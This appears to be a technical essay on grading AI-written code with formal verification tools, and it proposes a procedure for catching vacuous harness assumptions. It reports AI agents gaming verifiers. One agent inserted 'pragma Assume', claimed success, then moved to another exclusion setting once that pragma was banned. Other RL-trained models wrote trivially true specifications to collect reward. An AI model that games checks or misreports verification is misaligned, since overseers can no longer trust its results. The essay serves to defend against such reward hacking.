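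A benchmark can reuse one harness to grade every submission for the same task, so writing 100 harnesses takes the same 120 hours whether one model submits answers or fifty do. Reuse is only possible if the task fixes the function's name and arguments. When a model designs its own internal functions, the expert has to write new harnesses for each submission, and can examine only callers that the same model wrote.

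Experts also make lasting mistakes, such as the invalid packet length in FreeRTOS and the impossible condition around AWS's assertions.

Wildberger tried to reduce the work by having Google's Gemini draft the Intel harnesses while an engineer approved its plans. Each draft had to compile, then be packaged by a tool as a self-contained verification task, and then run in CBMC. Two of nine configurations got a task as far as CBMC. Wildberger calls those tasks formally verifiable in the thesis's abstract but says in the section on limitations that CBMC could verify none. The discrepancy may be partly because a task passed the last stage if CBMC didn't immediately return an error. The experiment therefore measured whether harnesses ran and provides no evidence about whether their assumptions were right.

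The packaging tool can also create tasks with an `assert(False)` after the setup or after the function call, which would expose contradictory assumptions. But in Wildberger's system, Gemini writes the file that requests these tasks. A grader should add the tasks itself, so that the author of the assumptions can't leave them out.

### The grader's own tools

The best argument for fixing a harness in advance is that it treats all submissions alike and no submitter can influence it. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, went further and used no separate harness. They ran ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C and C++, with the same settings on 8,918 complete programs that solve programming-contest tasks. Three AI models wrote 7,223 of the programs and people wrote the rest.

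The same settings still gave unequal results. At first ESBMC couldn't parse 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of those from Google's Gemma 3. The main cause was a header file included in 84% of the human programs and none of Gemma's. After the researchers replaced it and made two other small edits, the failure rates were 22% and 23%. But ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of all the programs.

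Those verdicts are hard to interpret. ESBMC reported a violation in 60% of the human programs it could decide, even though the contests had accepted all of them. Contest inputs usually stay within stated limits, but ESBMC isn't given those limits, so many of these violations are probably false alarms. The researchers switched off the division-by-zero check to avoid some of them, so a program could pass despite containing that error.

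They also limited every loop to ten passes and switched off unwinding assertions. If a program always runs a loop 26 times, once per letter of the alphabet, no execution gets past the loop within that limit. Any check after the loop therefore passes vacuously, even though nobody wrote an assumption.

A separate AI model can supply the missing preconditions. In *KaPilot*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write Kani contracts from a function's documentation. The agent that writes the contract doesn't see the function's code, because the researchers expected it to copy any mistakes in the code. With GPT-5, the system produced contracts that verified for 48 of 54 unsafe functions in Rust's standard library. Two of the researchers compared these with experts' contracts and judged 17 of the 48 (35%) to be incomplete or vacuous. Seven had stronger preconditions than the experts' versions,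 though weak postconditions were more common.

AutoSpec, an older method, writes specifications from the code. After the researchers adapted it to Kani, 40 of its specifications verified, but 23 of those (58%) were incomplete or vacuous. This supports hiding the code from whoever writes the harness, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

Existing tests also provide information about valid inputs. HarnessLLM, the harness generator by Wang and colleagues, takes a call from a test and replaces its constants with nondeterministic inputs. Before generating those inputs, it replays the original constants to confirm that the extracted code behaves as the test did. The paper's main bug example starts from a test with a ten-byte array, but the AI model restricted the array's length to less than ten. The finished harness found a real bug that needs only one byte, but it excludes the test's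 input. Repeating the replay on the finished harness would have revealed the exclusion.

Having different authors write the harness and the code isn't enough. In EVIDENT's test, nine of 40 bugs went undetected when an AI model chose the input ranges, compared with one when C's types determined them.

### What only the author of new code knows

Suppose a submission splits `put` into a public function that checks `n` and an internal function that writes to the array. The grader can't include a harness for the internal function in advance, so its tools might generate one that calls the function with every byte value of `n`. The checker would then report a false alarm at 16, a value the public function rejects. The model that wrote the code can supply the assumption that `n` is below 16 and identify the check that ensures it. Verifying only the public function would make this assumption unnecessary,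 but that works only if the program is small enough.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how much an agent can do when it writes both the code and its specification. Agents using GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. SPARK's prover proved all 49,280 conditions it was given. These results are stronger than a bounded model checker's because deductive proof covers any number of loop passes. For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agent needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable version.

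Code with real defects passed these proofs. The agent's FrodoKEM encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. The code passed the published test values for that set but failed those for the larger ones.

In SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving session keys. The standard requires HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id), where ‖ joins the parts, but the agent wrote HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id). The initial handshake succeeded because it doesn't use these keys. The error appeared when OpenSSH, an independent implementation, exchanged the first encrypted packet with the agent's code.

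The proofs for both modules covered only run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access, not whether the results match the standard. Checking assumptions would therefore not have found either defect.

A third case did involve assumptions. While working on another encryption scheme, the agent couldn't prove some conditions, so it added `pragma Assume`, SPARK's assume statement, and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and prohibited the pragma in the agent's instructions. The agent later began using a different setting to exclude code from the proof. Philipp couldn't prohibit that setting because some code, such as network access, legitimately needs it.

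This was not an isolated case. In the AutoSOUP comparison, Codex's inaccurate assumptions hid 14 of 60 vulnerabilities. Writing specifications is also difficult for models that write good code. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The strongest, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from a description 98% of the time but a correct specification only 57% of the time. It completed the full sequence of specification, code and proof for 7% of the problems.

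### Why a reward for "verified" favours strong assumptions

The model under test also has a conflict of interest if it writes the harness. Verification succeeds when E ∧ A ∧ ¬P has no solution. Adding an assumption B changes the formula to E ∧ A ∧ B ∧ ¬P, and every solution of this formula also solves the original. An extra assumption can therefore remove failures but can't create any, unless the grader also checks that callers respect it. The model can pass by correcting E, but strengthening A or weakening P also works and is often easier.

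This matters most in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned a high reward. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use a method called GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the four answers all contain the faulty `put`, each with one of the four harnesses discussed earlier, and the reward is 1 for "verified" and 0 otherwise. The three answers whose harnesses hide the bug earn 1, and the one whose harness exposes it earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantages are about +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the other. Training would make the only useful harness less likely, even if the model had no intentions and did not represent the difference between a good assumption and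 a bad one.

Researchers have seen this with specifications in Dafny. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded for passing the verifier learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned the full reward by calling a helper function that already contained the answer, and its outputs became short and repetitive. These models mostly exploited a weak P, but under the formula, a strong A would give a model the same advantage.

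*Re:Form* and SpecRL change the reward. *Re:Form* gives credit for preconditions at least as weak as a reference specification's and postconditions at least as strong, which requires a trusted reference. In SpecRL, Huang and colleagues instead run the program on chosen inputs and pair each input with a wrong output. The specification earns credit for each of these pairs it rejects.

The example is a function that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The four wrong input-output pairs give 14, 100 and 3 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. One specification has the precondition that the array is non-empty, and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects the 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99, because a specification doesn't constrain the output for inputs outside its precondition, so it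 scores one out of four. A specification with a contradictory precondition would accept all four wrong pairs and score zero.

The method penalises strong preconditions without requiring a reference contract. But it treats the program's outputs as correct, so it can't be used unchanged to grade code that may be faulty.

A model could also weaken a harness deliberately, but a grader can test the harness without knowing the motive.

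### Who writes the harness in current benchmarks

Recent benchmarks and training setups differ in who writes the harness. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) requires the model under test to rely entirely on its own specification. It argues that a flawed specification changes the later coding task, so scores for separate stages can't show how well the whole process works. This is a fair test of the complete workflow, but the model still has a conflict of interest unless something independent checks its specification.

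*RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of known Rust vulnerabilities, tested its own two-line Kani harness for an out-of-bounds write on the vulnerable and corrected versions of the code. The harness detected the bad write only in the vulnerable version.

| Setup | Verifier | Who restricts the inputs | Check for vacuous or weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | ESBMC | nobody; same settings for every program | none apparent |
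| *RustMizan* | Kani | benchmark's authors | comparison with corrected code |
| Wang and colleagues, KaPilot | Kani | separate AI agents | adds a false postcondition |
| Wang and colleagues, HarnessLLM | Kani | separate AI model | none apparent |
| *VeriContest*, end to end | Verus | model under test | scores the specification too |
| *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* | several languages | model under test | scores the whole chain |
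| *Re:Form* | Dafny | model in training | comparison with a reference |
| Huang and colleagues | Dafny | model in training | wrong outputs to reject |

Only the first of these uses a C or C++ model checker to grade complete AI-written programs. Mahmud and colleagues also list two older datasets of AI-written C programs, FormAI and FormAI-v2, which were labeled with ESBMC alone. None of these setups appears to have a published vacuity rate, the share of "verified" results that were vacuous. KaPilot's 35% is the closest figure, but it combines vacuous contracts with incomplete ones.

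### A grading procedure

The grader should control everything that decides the result, while the model supplies information that only it has. For `put`, they could divide the harness like this:

```rust
// Written by the model under test:
fn proposed(n: u8) -> bool { n != 16 }

// Written by the grader:
#[kani::proof]
fn graded_put() {
    let n: u8 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(proposed(n));
    kani::cover!();
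    let r = put(n);
    kani::cover!(r == 0);
    kani::cover!(r == -1);
    assert!((r == 0) == (n < 16));
}
```

The grader can replace `proposed` with `true` to run the proof without assumptions, or assert `proposed` for a known input. The grader should accept only a plain condition for `proposed`, because a longer function body could contain its own assume statement. The procedure has seven steps.

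1. Fix the entry point and input types. The grader compiles the submitted source itself, chooses the function to call and gives every number the full range of its type. This prevents the model from verifying a simplified copy, but stubs and loop limits can still exclude executions.

2. Collect the model's assumptions separately, with a reason for each. The grader first runs the proof without them. If it succeeds, the submission doesn't need them and they can't have affected the result. If it fails, the grader repeats the run with them. A list can't reveal restrictions that the model has left out, such as one inside its own input generator.

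3. Test for contradiction. At least one execution must satisfy the assumptions and return from the call. An assumption that admits a single input passes this test.

4. Require reachability. Every branch that executions reached without the assumptions should remain reachable with them, unless the model can explain the loss. An assumption like n ≠ 16 still passes.

5. Require the assumptions to admit known valid inputs, including values at the edges of ranges. For an internal function, the grader can run the public function's tests and record the arguments that arrive. This misses any excluded value that isn't in the set.

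6. Require the proof to fail on planted defects. A harness that still succeeds has hidden a known bug. Bugs unlike the planted ones can escape.

7. Have a person review the remaining assumptions against the callers and the documentation. Amusuo and colleagues describe judging such assumptions automatically as an open problem. The reviewer may overlook a caller, or accept documentation that is wrong.

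If a submission fails any of steps 3 to 6, or the reviewer rejects an assumption in step 7, the grader marks the proof void.

KaPilot carries out step 3 with a version of the `assert(false)` test. After a successful proof, it adds a postcondition that is always false and runs Kani again. This caught a mistake in a contract for `as_flattened`, which turns a sequence of fixed-size arrays into one flat sequence. The documentation sets a condition on the length when the elements take up no memory. The first contract instead required the elements to take up no memory, a requirement that ordinary types such as integers can never meet. The agent then corrected the contract. The faulty contract would have passed if the harness had used only elements that take up no memory, so a grader has to repeat the test for ordinary types.

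### Choosing defects to plant

If the task specifies the function's interface, the easiest place to plant a defect is a correct reference solution. Suppose the grader changes the comparison in a correct `put` from `n < 16` to `n <= 20`. With the assumption n ≠ 16, the proof still fails because 17 causes a bad write, so the harness passes the test even though it excludes 16. If the grader instead changes the comparison to `n <= 16`, 16 is the only failing input, and the proof succeeds when it should fail, which exposes the bad assumption. Small changes at the edge of a range are therefore more useful than obvious defects.

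Without a reference solution, the grader can test the harness by changing the submission itself, for example by removing a bounds check. Some changes have no effect because another check does the same job, so the harness has no error to find. To rule these out, the grader can first run the changed program on an ordinary input that callers can send, and keep the change only if that run shows the error.

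The grader must also look at which check fails. In *RustMizan*, the corrected code no longer contained the bad write, but Kani still reported a failure because the fix had added an assertion about capacity. A grader that compared only the final verdicts would have treated the two versions as the same.

### A hypothetical set of 100 submissions

Suppose a model submits 100 functions with assumptions for each. Unknown to the grader, 68 functions are correct and 32 are faulty. Without the assumptions, 30 functions verify. With them, another 58 verify and the remaining 12 fail, so a grader that counts successful verifications reports a score of 88%.

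| Stage | Newly void | Still verified | Faulty code among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | – | 88 | 22 |
| Contradiction test | 8 | 80 | 18 |
| Reachability | 10 | 70 | 13 |
| Known valid inputs | 9 | 61 | 8 |
| Planted defects | 7 | 54 | 5 |
| Human review | 4 | 50 | 3 |

The reviewer reads assumptions for only 24 submissions, because 30 of the 54 that reach this stage need none. In the end, 50 submissions are verified, 12 fail and 38 are void. Three faulty functions still pass. One might return a wrong result that no property covers, and the other two might depend on excluded values that neither the tests nor the reviewer considered.

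Void proofs should stay in the total and earn no credit, which makes the score 50%. Leaving them out would give 50 out of 62, or 81%, but a model could then improve its score by adding a contradictory assumption whenever it predicted that a function would fail. If it did this for all 12 failures, its score would be 50 out of 50.

A void proof is not evidence that the code is wrong. In this example, 19 of the 38 void submissions contain correct code. The grader could return the assumptions to the model for another attempt, or ask an expert to write them. If either approach gave the right verdict on all 38, the final count would be 69 verified and 31 failed, close to the true 68 and 32.

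Another attempt also gives the model a chance to adapt to the tests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, measured a similar effect in automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. After they repaired the checks using a set of 209 planted defects, the checks caught all of them. When they introduced new kinds of defect without changing the checks, 23.3% of those got through. A grader that allows retries should therefore keep some planted defects and known inputs hidden and replace them regularly.
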